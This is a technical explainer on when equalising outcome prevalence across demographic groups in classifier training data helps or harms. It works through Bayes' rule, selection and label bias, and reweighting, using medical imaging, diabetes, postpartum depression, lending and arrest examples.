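# Equalising outcome prevalence across demographic groups in training data: when it helps, when it harms, and how to tell

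## Background: what a classifier learns from unequal outcome rates

A classifier is a program that learns from past records to predict an outcome for new people, such as whether a patient has a disease, a borrower will default, or the police will arrest someone again. The outcome is often more common in some demographic groups than in others, whether the groups are defined by sex, age or self-reported race. Group membership then helps predict the outcome. Some developers don't want their model to use this information, so they resample or reweight the training records until every group has the same outcome rate. Whether this is a good idea depends mostly on why the rates differed. Equalising corrects an error if the difference came from how someone assembled the dataset, but if it reflects a real difference, such as in who falls ill, equalising removes accurate information and can make the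 predictions worse.

### Terms and a running example

*Prevalence*, also called the base rate, is the share of a group that has the outcome. Differences in prevalence between groups, or *prevalence gaps*, are common in real datasets. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports how often scans are labelled with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in two public collections of chest X-rays. In CheXpert, the label appears on 41% of scans from White patients, 42% from Asian patients and 33% from Black patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the figures are 27%, 27% and 16%. The disease and the groups are the same in both collections, so the figures must partly reflect which patients each collection includes and how its scans are labelled.

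The arithmetic from here on uses an invented training set of 10,000 patients in two groups, A and B. These could be men and women, or people under and over 60. The outcome is whether each patient has a given disease.

| Group | Patients | Cases | Non-cases | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 7,200 | 10% |
| B | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 20% |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,200 | 8,800 | 12% |

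Most classifiers first produce a *risk score*, a number between 0 and 1 for each person. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. To act on the score, someone has to pick a *threshold*, the score at or above which a person counts as positive. Doctors often recommend 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

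A threshold determines two error rates. The *false negative rate* is the share of true cases that the model misses. If it flags 240 of the 400 cases in group B, it misses 160, so the rate is 40%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that the model flags. If it flags 240 of the 1,600 healthy patients in group B, the rate is 15%.

*Calibration* means that predicted risk matches observed risk, so that 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A model can be calibrated for a whole population without being calibrated within each group. If it gave all 10,000 patients a risk of 12%, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but would overstate the risk in group A and badly understate it in group B. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Classification* defines calibration by group as a separate and stricter condition.

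*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random non-case. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a validation study of 894 women. AUROC measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although clinicians following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

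### The same signs, a different risk

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% risk is 0.20/0.80, or one to four. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone examines the patient, and they come from prevalence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a sign is among cases than among non-cases. Clinicians know the same formula with "pre-test" and "post-test" instead of "prior" and "posterior". *Bayes at the Bedside* uses these terms when applying the formula to a blood marker for multiple sclerosis.

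Suppose a certain shadow on a scan appears in 60% of cases and 15% of non-cases in both groups. Its likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.15 = 4. Now take two patients with this shadow, one from each group.

- Group A: prior odds 0.10/0.90 = 1/9. Multiply by 4 to get 4/9, which is a risk of 4/13, or 31%.
- Group B: prior odds 0.20/0.80 = 1/4. Multiply by 4 to get 1, which is a risk of 50%.

Counting patients gives the same result. In group A, 480 cases and 1,080 non-cases have the shadow, so about 31% of patients with it are cases. In group B, 240 cases and 240 non-cases have it, so the figure is 50%. A clinic that treats at a threshold of 40% would therefore treat a patient with the shadow from group B but not one from group A.

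Doctors routinely reason the same way, and few patients would want them to stop, so the practice is not necessarily discrimination. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a positive blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of about 10. For an 80-year-old man with an assumed prior of 80%, the result raises the probability of cancer to about 98%. For a 25-year-old with an assumed prior of 0.5%, the same result leaves it below 5%.

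The calculation assumes that the sign is equally informative in both groups, which is only roughly true in practice. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which, as a disease became more prevalent, tests gave more false positives among healthy people but detected about the same share of cases. The real gap between two groups' risks can therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than the difference in prevalence alone would produce.

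A model learns to use group membership without being told to because it helps predict the outcome. Ranking the 10,000 patients by the shadow alone gives an AUROC of 0.725. Ranking them by shadow and group together raises it to 0.758, with no new information about anybody's lungs. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the records, so the model will tend to use group membership wherever the input reveals it.

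How far it can do so depends on how well the input reveals the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the predicted risk as a mixture. For two groups it reads:

P(case | scan) = P(case | scan, A) × P(A | scan) + P(case | scan, B) × P(B | scan)

If a scan shows the shadow and its other features make it 90% likely that the patient belongs to group B, the risk is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 31%, or about 48%, close to the 50% for group B. If nothing on the scan apart from the shadow indicates the patient's group, the chance of belonging to group B is only 24% (480 of the 2,040 patients with the shadow), and the risk is 35% for everyone with the shadow. The two patients' risks differ more as their group becomes easier to infer from the scan.

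### Dropping the group column

*Classification* explains that deleting the column that records the group usually doesn't stop a classifier from using group membership, because the remaining features contain much the same information. For example, a single visit to Pinterest is slightly more likely to come from a woman, which is very weak evidence of the visitor's gender. But a whole browsing history contains hundreds of such hints, and together they identify gender quite accurately. Training without the column therefore produces practically the same function.

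In medical imaging, group information often can't be removed by deleting a column, because the input is a picture. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recognise the group in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUROCs ranged from 0.642, for sex in one set of retinal photographs, to 0.986, for sex in MIMIC chest X-rays. A model's features can reveal the group even if the model wasn't trained to recognise it. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), the features of three ready-made image encoders revealed race on CheXpert with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.78, and sex with AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00.

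In the largest survey of this kind, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million stained tissue slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. They trained models to predict sex, age group and self-reported race from slides of 25 organs (19 for sex, leaving out organs such as the prostate and ovary).

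| Attribute | Mean AUROC | Lowest organ | Highest organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.594 (pancreas) | 0.970 (stomach) |
| Age group | 0.733 | 0.545 (pancreas) | 0.882 (breast) |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | 0.526 (pancreas) | 0.793 (skin) |

Diseases that are more common in one group seem to explain only a small part of the models' ability to predict sex, race and age. When Chen and colleagues compared only patients with similar diagnoses, the mean AUROC fell by about 0.01 for sex and race and about 0.02 for age. They are cautious about explaining the rest, which could come from the tissue, the choice of whom to biopsy, or how the laboratory prepared the slides.

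### Detecting a group is not the same as using it

None of these figures proves that a *disease* model uses group membership. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and Glocker and colleagues demonstrate why. The usual check is to freeze a trained disease model, attach a new final layer, and train that layer to predict race from the model's internal features. On CheXpert, this gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. But the same check gave 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 on a network with random weights. A positive result is therefore necessary, but far from sufficient, to show that a model uses race.

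Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that some detectability of group membership is unavoidable. In the running example, a flawless model could have only one internal feature, whether the patient has the disease. Group B makes up 33% of patients with the disease and 18% of those without it, so that feature would predict a patient's group better than chance even though the model uses only the disease.

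Still, models do use the clue. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tested six image models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, in twelve pairings of model and disease task. He removed the directions in each model's features that encode age and sex, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left. Performance fell in all twelve pairings, by at most 0.09 AUROC, for glaucoma in a small dataset called PAPILA. The drop could mean that the classifiers had relied on the link between demographics and diagnosis, or that ageing and glaucoma look alike in the eye, so that erasing one damages the other. To separate these explanations, he paired each patient with a healthy person of nearly the same age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis, and erased again. On PAPILA, with 79 such pairs, the loss was no longer detectable. Matching on age also removed nearly all of the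 loss for pleural effusion. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and for glaucoma in a second, larger set of retinal photographs, most models kept a small loss until he matched on sex as well. After that, no remaining loss exceeded 0.005 AUROC, the limit of what the test could resolve, which showed that the classifiers had been relying on the link between demographics and diagnosis.

Sharma calls every such case a shortcut, but in the sense that matters for balancing, a *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but would not do so in the intended setting. For example, a model that recognises polar bears by the snow behind them fails on a polar bear standing on grass. In PAPILA, age is only partly a shortcut. The healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, which exaggerates the link between age and glaucoma. But glaucoma does become far more common with age,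 so part of what the classifier learned would hold up in an eye clinic. The matched test is good evidence that a model uses age, but it cannot show how much of that use is a mistake.

### Three things called "balancing"

The remedy has a naming problem. Developers use "balancing" for at least three operations, and two of them leave the prevalence gap in place.

| Training data | Prevalence in A | Prevalence in B | Overall |
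|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Equal group sizes | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Equal outcome classes | 45% | 65% | 50% |
| Equal prevalence in every group | 12% | 12% | 12% |

We can equalise group sizes by, for instance, keeping a random 2,000 of the 8,000 patients in group A. This helps when a group has too few examples to learn from, but patients in group B are still twice as likely as those in group A to be cases. The "demographic balancing" in the Mount Sinai study equalises group sizes.

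Developers equalise the outcome classes when an outcome is rare. Here, that means keeping all 1,200 cases and drawing 1,200 non-cases at random, which widens the gap between the two groups' outcome rates from 10 percentage points to 20 but leaves their odds ratio at 2.25.

From here on, the subject is equal prevalence in every group, technically called *joint balancing* because it makes outcome and group statistically independent in the training data, usually by giving some patients more weight than others. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) also distinguish this from balancing groups or classes separately, which does not produce that independence.

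Papers use different names for the same kind of balancing, so it helps to check the counts for each group and outcome. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) uses "joint balance" for making every combination of group and outcome equally large. In the running example, that could mean cutting all four cells to 400 patients, which equalises prevalence but sets it at 50%. The choice of what to balance made a large difference in the paper's experiment, which trained models to infer a person's profession from a short biography and compared how often they were right for men and for women. The gap was 16.0 points without balancing and 15.6 after equalising the weight of men and women. Making every combination equal reduced it to 7.4, but accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 74.7%.

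### Would the gap exist in the deployment population?

The *deployment population* is the people on whom a clinic, bank or court will use the model, with the true prevalence in each group. Whether balancing helps or harms depends on whether the gap in the training data also exists in this population. If the disease really is twice as common in group B, then 31% and 50% are the right answers for the two patients with the shadow, and balancing would bring them closer together and make them less accurate. If group B's patients came mostly from a specialist hospital that sees only the sickest, the 50% partly reflects that hospital's referrals and will be too high for a family doctor's patients.

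It can be hard to tell whether a recorded difference in prevalence is real, as in postpartum depression. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, note that even models corrected for bias have rated White mothers at higher risk than mothers from racial and ethnic minorities, probably because minority mothers are less likely to receive screening and treatment. If their cases go unrecorded, reweighting may partly correct the error. But if a minority group's true prevalence is higher and the records are accurate, the same reweighting lowers that group's predicted risk and causes more of its cases to be missed. More data of the same kind would not settle which is true because, as Jones and Glocker stress, opposing causal accounts can fit the same dataset equally well. Settling it requires evidence from outside the dataset about who was included and how they were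 diagnosed.

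## Finding out whether the gap comes from data collection

Suppose a hospital's records show a disease in 31% of its patients from group A and 18% of those from group B. There are at least three possible explanations. The disease may be more common in group A. It may be equally common in both groups, but people in group A may reach the hospital more easily when they fall ill. Or 31% of patients in both groups may have the disease, and doctors may have missed about four in ten of group B's cases. Reweighting can often correct a gap caused by unequal access to the hospital, but if the cause is missed diagnoses, the recorded diagnoses themselves need to be more accurate.

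### Three kinds of disparity

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort such histories by what differs between the groups. They start with a patient who has an underlying condition that nobody observes directly. The condition produces signs on a scan, and somebody gives the scan a label, such as a diagnosis. The scan also has features that reveal the patient's group. The dataset is unbiased if these features add nothing to the disease signs when predicting the label:

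P(label | disease signs, group features) = P(label | disease signs)

This equation can fail if a causal path links the group to the condition, its signs or its label. The paper gives a fair and an unfair example of each kind of path.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to the skin clinic that supplies the data |
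| Presentation | What the condition looks like | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| Annotation | How people or programs assign the label | Doctors consider age when deciding between osteoporosis and similar diseases | A program labels X-rays from written reports and reads English better than Spanish |

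A path is fair if the model should use the information it carries, and unfair if the model should ignore it. The two examples in each row have different causal structures, but nobody could tell which is which from the data alone. A better model wouldn't help, because a model that made no errors on the dataset would reproduce the dataset's bias exactly.

To tell fair paths from unfair ones, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model deployed in an unbiased setting and considering whether the path would still exist. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, but the link between race and skin disease would disappear if it arose only because some people couldn't get to the clinic. They also suggest considering whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference, and whether a medical ethicist would accept using the group information.

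The test requires the imagined setting to be "unbiased". If the clinic that will use the model misses as many of group B's cases as the clinic that supplied the data, under-diagnosis will persist in deployment but still be unfair. The setting may therefore have to be hypothetical, and the paper itself calls the test simplistic. The test is also useful only to a developer who already knows the cause of the gap.

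### Who entered the dataset

The effect of selection bias on prevalence follows from counting. Take a group of N people with true prevalence p. Let s₁ be the share of its cases that enter the dataset, and s₀ the share of its non-cases. The dataset then contains N × p × s₁ cases and N × (1 − p) × s₀ non-cases. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that the developer observes:

observed odds = true odds × (share of cases sampled ÷ share of non-cases sampled)

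Bayes' rule applies here too, with entry into the dataset replacing the shadow on the scan. In this example, there are 10,000 people from each group, and a disease affects 10% of both.

| Group | Cases in dataset | Non-cases in dataset | Observed odds | Observed prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 1,800 of 9,000 (20%) | 1/9 × 4 = 4/9 | 30.8% |
| B | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1,800 of 9,000 (20%) | 1/9 × 2 = 2/9 | 18.2% |

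These are the hospital's 31% and 18%, although the disease is no more common in group A.

Only the ratio of the two shares matters. If the hospital had seen 8% of group A's cases and 2% of its non-cases, it would have far fewer records from group A, but the observed prevalence would still be 30.8%. Under-representation therefore doesn't create a prevalence gap by itself. Oversampling cases to the same degree in both groups doesn't create one either, though it can widen a real gap. With a ratio of 4 in both groups, true rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 31% and 50%.

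Reweighting can undo this kind of selection if the developer knows the true prevalence from an outside source. Each case gets a weight equal to the true odds divided by the observed odds, which is 1/4 in group A and 1/2 in group B. Each group then has the equivalent of 200 cases and 1,800 non-cases, a prevalence of 10%. The target has to be the true rate, because equalising both groups at the dataset's average of 25% (1,200 of 4,800) would also close the gap but would make the model overstate everyone's risk.

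The repair works if selection depended only on group and outcome. Then the 400 cases from group B that entered the dataset look like the 600 that did not, so every sign has the right likelihood ratio in the data and only the prior odds are wrong.

Reweighting fails if one group's sample contains only severe cases. Suppose half of all cases are severe and half are mild, and the shadow appears in 90% of severe cases, 30% of mild cases and 15% of non-cases. The shadow then appears in 60% of all cases, as in the earlier example. If people in group B see a specialist only when they are very ill, all 400 of their sampled cases are severe. Reweighting still brings the group's prevalence to 10%, but the shadow appears in 90% of its recorded cases, so the likelihood ratio looks like 6 when it is 4. A patient from group B with the shadow gets a predicted risk of 40% when the correct figure is 31%.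 A patient without the shadow gets 1.3% when it should be 5%, and this underestimate affects most people with mild disease, because 70% of them have no shadow.

As in the ultrasound example from the table, selection has changed what the disease looks like in group B's records as well as how common it appears. Jones and colleagues think it is unclear whether, in general, anything except better data can fix an unfair presentation disparity.

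Lending data are selective because a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 10% of applicants in both groups would default. Loan officers approve 90% of the applicants from group A who would repay and 60% of those who would default. They are stricter with group B and approve 60% and 20%, respectively. By the same formula, the recorded default rates are 6.9% in group A and 3.6% in group B, so the group that faced the stricter standard looks safer. Ionescu and colleagues note that lenders have in fact historically approved fewer Black applicants than White applicants with equivalent qualifications.

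Whether reweighting would help depends on how the officers chose whom to approve. If they considered only income and credit history, and the model has both, approved and rejected applicants with the same income and credit history would default equally often. The model's predictions would already be right for the kinds of applicant that the lender accepted, and reweighting would distort them. But if the officers also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, approved applicants may be safer than rejected ones with the same income and credit history, and the lender can't tell how much safer from the records of approved applicants.

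### How people recorded the outcome

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias by comparing the recorded label with the outcome that the developer really wants to predict. Label bias exists if the two agree more often in one group than in another:

P(recorded = intended | group A) ≠ P(recorded = intended | group B)

Errors can also differ in direction. If doctors wrongly diagnose 5% of the people in group A and miss cases amounting to 5% of the people in group B, the labels are equally accurate in both groups, but the records overstate the disease in group A and understate it in group B. Nobody can detect either problem from the records alone, because they don't record the intended outcome.

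Suppose 10% of group B have the disease, and doctors record half of these cases as negative. Among 10,000 people in the group, the records show 500 cases, or 5%. The other 500 cases are among the 9,500 recorded negatives, so about 5% of those negatives have the disease. A developer who knows the true rate could give each recorded case a weight of about 2.1 to bring the group's weighted prevalence back to 10%. This would correct the group's average predicted risk, but whether the increase went to the right people would depend on which cases the doctors missed.

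| Group B's records, after reweighting to 10% | Predicted risk with the shadow | Predicted risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every case recorded (correct risk) | 30.8% | 5.0% |
| Doctors missed half of the cases at random | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Doctors missed all the mild cases | 38.8% | 1.3% |

If the doctors missed cases at random, reweighting comes close to the correct risks. (Doubling the predictions of a model trained on the original records would give the exact risks, since each true case had an even chance of being diagnosed.) But mild cases are probably easier to miss. If those are the missing ones, reweighting gives more weight to the severe cases that doctors already find, and the model still treats signs of mild disease as signs of health. The missed patients' scans are in the dataset but wrongly labelled as healthy, and weights that depend only on group and recorded outcome can't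 distinguish them from correctly labelled healthy patients' scans.

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) makes the same distinction for chest X-rays. In *population shift*, groups differ in characteristics such as age. In *prevalence shift*, they differ in how common each disease is. In both cases, the relationship between image features and correct labels stays the same, so resampling, reweighting or adjusting thresholds can correct the resulting disparities, provided the developer already knows the makeup of the population the model is meant for. In *annotation shift*, people mislabel one group more often than another, so similar images get different labels. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy for this, and possibly the only one. This slightly overstates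 the need for relabelling when errors are random and occur at a known rate, but developers seldom have grounds to assume that errors are random.

How much label bias harms a group also depends on how easily the model can recognise that group. In each of the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute described earlier, Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, then tested the resulting disease models on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where a classifier recognised the group with an AUROC below 0.9. In those datasets, the mislabelled group mostly benefited from what the model had learned from the other group's correct labels. As the group became easier to recognise, the model's accuracy on it fell further, because the model could learn a separate, faulty rule for that group.

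More data from the same source may make a model less fair. Li and colleagues used US census records in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earn more than $50,000 a year. They treated income as an imperfect stand-in for a fairer measure, such as what people's skills deserve, and simulated that measure by changing some women's labels until the two rates matched. They then used a method designed to improve fairness to choose which records to add to the training data. As the data grew, the difference in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against recorded income but widened when measured against the simulated labels.

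### Missed diabetes and missed depression

Diabetes is a useful test case because a blood test can find people whom doctors have missed. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used data on 18,000 adults from NHANES, a US health survey in which participants report whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also have their blood tested. The researchers trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, then compared its predictions with a label that also counted cases found by the blood test. The predicted risks were too low in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers think unequal access to healthcare is part of the reason, since people who see a doctor less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis. Checking the model's calibration against doctors'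 diagnoses wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model can predict diagnoses accurately and still underestimate disease.

Label bias can also hide a real gap. In *Ethnic differences in prevalence of actionable HbA1c levels in UK Biobank*, blood tests of women aged 55 to 64 revealed undiagnosed diabetes in 0.6% of White participants, 4.2% of Black participants and 4.7% of South Asian participants. Diabetes is more common among Black and South Asian women, so these figures don't prove that doctors miss a larger share of their cases. But a dataset of diagnoses would omit all these undiagnosed cases and so understate the difference in prevalence, and equalising prevalence would shrink the gap further below its true size.

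Postpartum depression is harder to check because it has no blood test, but researchers can ask mothers about their symptoms. *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders* (Hall, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) linked a survey of mothers in Michigan to their claims under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Among mothers who reported symptoms of depression, 44.5% of White mothers and 27.2% of Black mothers had a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and stressful life events did not remove the difference.

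Diagnosis rates this far apart can reverse a gap. Suppose the condition really affected 15% of White mothers and 20% of Black mothers. The claims would then show it in 6.7% of White mothers and 5.4% of Black mothers. Equalising the recorded rates would raise the predicted risk for Black mothers only to about the level for White mothers, which would still be too low. The true rates are debated, but a higher rate among Black mothers is plausible. *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* cites a study of 655 women in which the adjusted odds of early depressive symptoms were 2.16 times as high for Black women as for White women.

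Unequal screening may explain some of the missed diagnoses. *Perinatal depression screening practices in a large health system* (Sidebottom, Vacquier and colleagues, 2020) covers women in Minnesota who gave birth in 2016 and returned for a visit within three months. Clinics screened 66.6% of the White women for postpartum depression but only 48.9% of the African American women.

However, a survey by Haight and colleagues across seven US jurisdictions found no racial difference in whether mothers with symptoms reported having a diagnosis. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of those mothers were reporting their own judgement rather than a clinician's, which the claims data would exclude.

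Changing the label can change which group a model flags more often. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) defined postpartum depression by patients' scores on screening questionnaires. Its models, covering 19,430 patients, flagged more patients from racial and ethnic minorities and missed fewer of their cases, the opposite of the usual bias. The predictions were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.602 and 0.635.

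### Arrests in place of offences

Criminal justice has a similar problem, but without a good way to check the labels. Developers of risk assessment tools want to predict whether someone will offend again, but they usually train the tools on whether the police arrested that person again. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but one group lives in a more heavily patrolled neighbourhood. If the police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in that group and 40% of those in the other, the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. Li and colleagues cite a warning from Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell that a model can appear fair when predicting re-arrest but be unfair when predicting reoffending.

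In this invented example, equalising the two rates would move the predictions in the right direction, but it could move them in the wrong direction if reoffending rates really differed. A hospital can check whether rates really differ by testing people's blood, but a court can't test a sample of defendants for unrecorded crimes. The case for balancing arrest data therefore rests on assumptions about policing that are much harder to verify.

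### Why the usual test set doesn't reveal label bias

Developers normally hold back a random part of their dataset to test the model. This doesn't expose label bias, because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. In the earlier example, doctors missed 500 of 1,000 cases in group B. A flawless model would flag all 1,000 patients, and 500 of them would appear as false positives. Its measured false positive rate would be 5% in group B and zero in group A, where the records are correct. A model that copied the doctors' mistakes would get a perfect score in both groups.

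Bernhardt and colleagues raised this objection to a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. That study found that chest X-ray models were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if they came from underserved groups, and it concluded that the models were underdiagnosing these patients. That conclusion depends on the test labels being largely correct in every group. But the training labels came from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the model couldn't have learned to underdiagnose from them.

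Differences in prevalence could also explain some of the result. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 have the label "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A single threshold would produce different error rates in these groups even if every label were correct. The experiment therefore couldn't separate a biased model from a biased dataset, although, as Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't mean that the models were fair.

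### Checking where a gap comes from

The first step is to compare the dataset with an outside figure for the true prevalence in each group. This figure can come from a disease registry or a population survey, but a survey that tested everyone is better because a registry built from diagnoses misses undiagnosed cases. The source should cover people like those the model will serve, with the same ages and the same definition of the outcome. If it shows the same gap as the dataset, the gap is probably real. If it shows no gap, the dataset's gap is a collection artefact, and the remaining checks can show whether selection or labelling caused it.

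The outside figure has to be specific to each group. *Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) describes preparing a model of postpartum depression for use at an academic medical centre. The records showed depression after 9.8% of deliveries in 2019, which Liu and colleagues thought probably reflected who received treatment. Two of the five versions they compared used weights based on a published rate of one in seven. A single rate like this can correct the overall level of risk, but it can't show whether the true rates differ between groups.

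A dataset's prevalence can match the outside figure even when data collection is flawed, because two errors can cancel out. In the selection example, group B's true prevalence of 10% appeared as 18%. If doctors had then missed half the sampled cases, the dataset would show 9%, close to the true figure.

The next step is to compare how often people in each group are referred and tested, ideally among people with similar symptoms. A large difference suggests that some of one group's cases are missing from the dataset or mislabelled. Equal rates suggest equal access to the test, but the diagnosis that follows may still differ between groups. In *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis*, Ryckman, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied 79,992 deliveries in an Indiana health system. Compared with White women, Black women had 1.23 times the odds of screening but only 0.60 times the odds of a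 diagnosis. For Asian women, the figures were 1.31 and 0.16.

A group may have fewer depression diagnoses because it has less depression or because more of its cases are missed. Ryckman and colleagues cite Minnesota research that suggests missed cases during pregnancy. Among women with high screening scores, Black women had 0.40 times White women's odds of a diagnosis, though no such difference appeared after birth. Screening patterns also vary by place. According to *Who is screened for perinatal mental health?*, Hispanic and Asian women in a Californian health system were more likely than White women to complete postpartum screening, whereas Asian women in Minnesota were less likely to do so. A developer therefore needs the screening rates from the hospitals that supplied the data. It also helps to check whether the test works equally well in each group. Li and colleagues cite evidence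 that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

The third check is to have experts relabel a random sample of records without knowing the patients' groups. The sample must include recorded negatives, since that is where the missed cases are. If 5% of group B's negatives have the disease, a sample of 300 should contain about 15 cases. If the experts find none in 300, the true share is probably below 1%. If the groups have similar error rates in the same direction, label bias is unlikely to explain the gap. If the errors differ between groups, the developer should correct the labels or find a better outcome to predict before considering weights.

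Relabelling works best where experts can look at the original evidence again. CheXpert's labels came from a program that read radiologists' reports, and a comparison with radiologists' own labels gave an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding". (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) But rereading the records won't reveal depression that nobody asked about, so the developer would have to contact patients or use a survey like the one in Michigan. Hiding a patient's group is a mistake where doctors have good reason to consider it, as with age and osteoporosis.

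The developer can then compare how severe the disease was in each group's cases when they entered the dataset, using measures such as tumour stage or symptom score. Similar severity supports the assumption behind reweighting, that the sampled cases resemble the missing ones. If one group's cases are more severe, its members may be reaching care late, in which case the developer needs to collect milder cases from that group. Greater severity can also have a biological cause, so it helps to check the time between first symptoms and referral.

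The final check is to calculate the gap separately for each hospital or clinic. If it disappears within sites, it comes from differences between them, for example because most of group B's records come from a specialist hospital. A gap that stays about the same at sites with different referral rules and labelling methods is more likely to be real, although a bias common to every site would produce the same pattern. In the Minnesota study, the clinic was the strongest predictor of whether a woman was screened. After Sidebottom and colleagues adjusted for it, African American women's odds of postpartum screening were 0.81 times those of White women, and the confidence interval just included 1 (no difference).

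The gap will sometimes have more than one cause. Take the original training set, in which 10% of group A and 20% of group B have the disease. Suppose a reliable survey puts the true rates at 10% and 14%, and the other checks show that the labels are accurate and severity is similar. Four points of the ten-point gap are then real, and six come from selection. The developer should give each of group B's cases a weight of 0.65, which brings the group's prevalence to 14%, and leave group A's weights unchanged. Equalising prevalence would also remove the real four-point difference.

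If relabelling also turns up missed cases, the developer should correct the labels before recalculating prevalence and choosing the weights, because the selection formula assumes accurate labels. Without an outside prevalence figure for each group, any choice of weights depends on an assumption about how much of the gap is real. Jones and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions openly, since every method of correcting bias relies on them.

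## Gaps that reflect real differences in disease or anatomy

When a gap also exists in the deployment population, closing it in the training data removes correct information. Some real gaps are very large. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* projects from registry data that US doctors will diagnose invasive breast cancer in 321,910 women and 2,670 men in 2026, a ratio of about 120 to one.

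Dementia prevalence varies almost as much with age. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that Alzheimer's dementia affects 5.2% of Americans aged 65 to 74, 13.8% of those aged 75 to 84, and 35.8% of those aged 85 and over. These figures come from a long-running Chicago study that examined all its participants, so they include people whom doctors had never diagnosed. However, one small area may not represent the whole country.

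SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, which draws on US cancer registries, gives a rate of 22.3 new melanoma cases per 100,000 people a year. The American Cancer Society puts the lifetime risk at about 3% for White people, 0.5% for Hispanic people and 0.1% for Black people. Lighter skin is a major risk factor, and race and ethnicity are only rough proxies for skin colour.

These national figures won't suit every model. Acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on palms, soles and under nails, is rare in everyone. *Acral lentiginous melanoma incidence by sex, race, ethnicity, and stage* gives yearly rates of 1.8 per million for Black people and 2.3 per million for White people, so a model for photographs of feet should not start from a thirtyfold difference in risk. The gap in breast cancer between the sexes will also be much smaller at a breast clinic than in the population, because men don't have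 routine mammograms and most who attend have found a lump.

Melanoma data can also combine a real gap in prevalence with a disparity in how advanced the disease is at diagnosis. In *Differences in Thickness-Specific Incidence and Factors Associated With Cutaneous Melanoma*, 20.7% of 816 Black patients had tumours in the thickest category, compared with 6.3% of 170,155 White patients. Such records would provide few examples of early melanoma on dark skin for training a model, and changing the prevalence wouldn't add any.

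### What a model loses by ignoring a real gap

Suppose that, at every age, 60% of people with dementia and 15% of people without it fail a short memory test. Bayes' rule then gives the following risks.

| Age | Prevalence | Risk after failing | Risk after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 5.2% | 18% | 2.5% |
| 75–84 | 13.8% | 39% | 7% |
| 85 and over | 35.8% | 69% | 21% |
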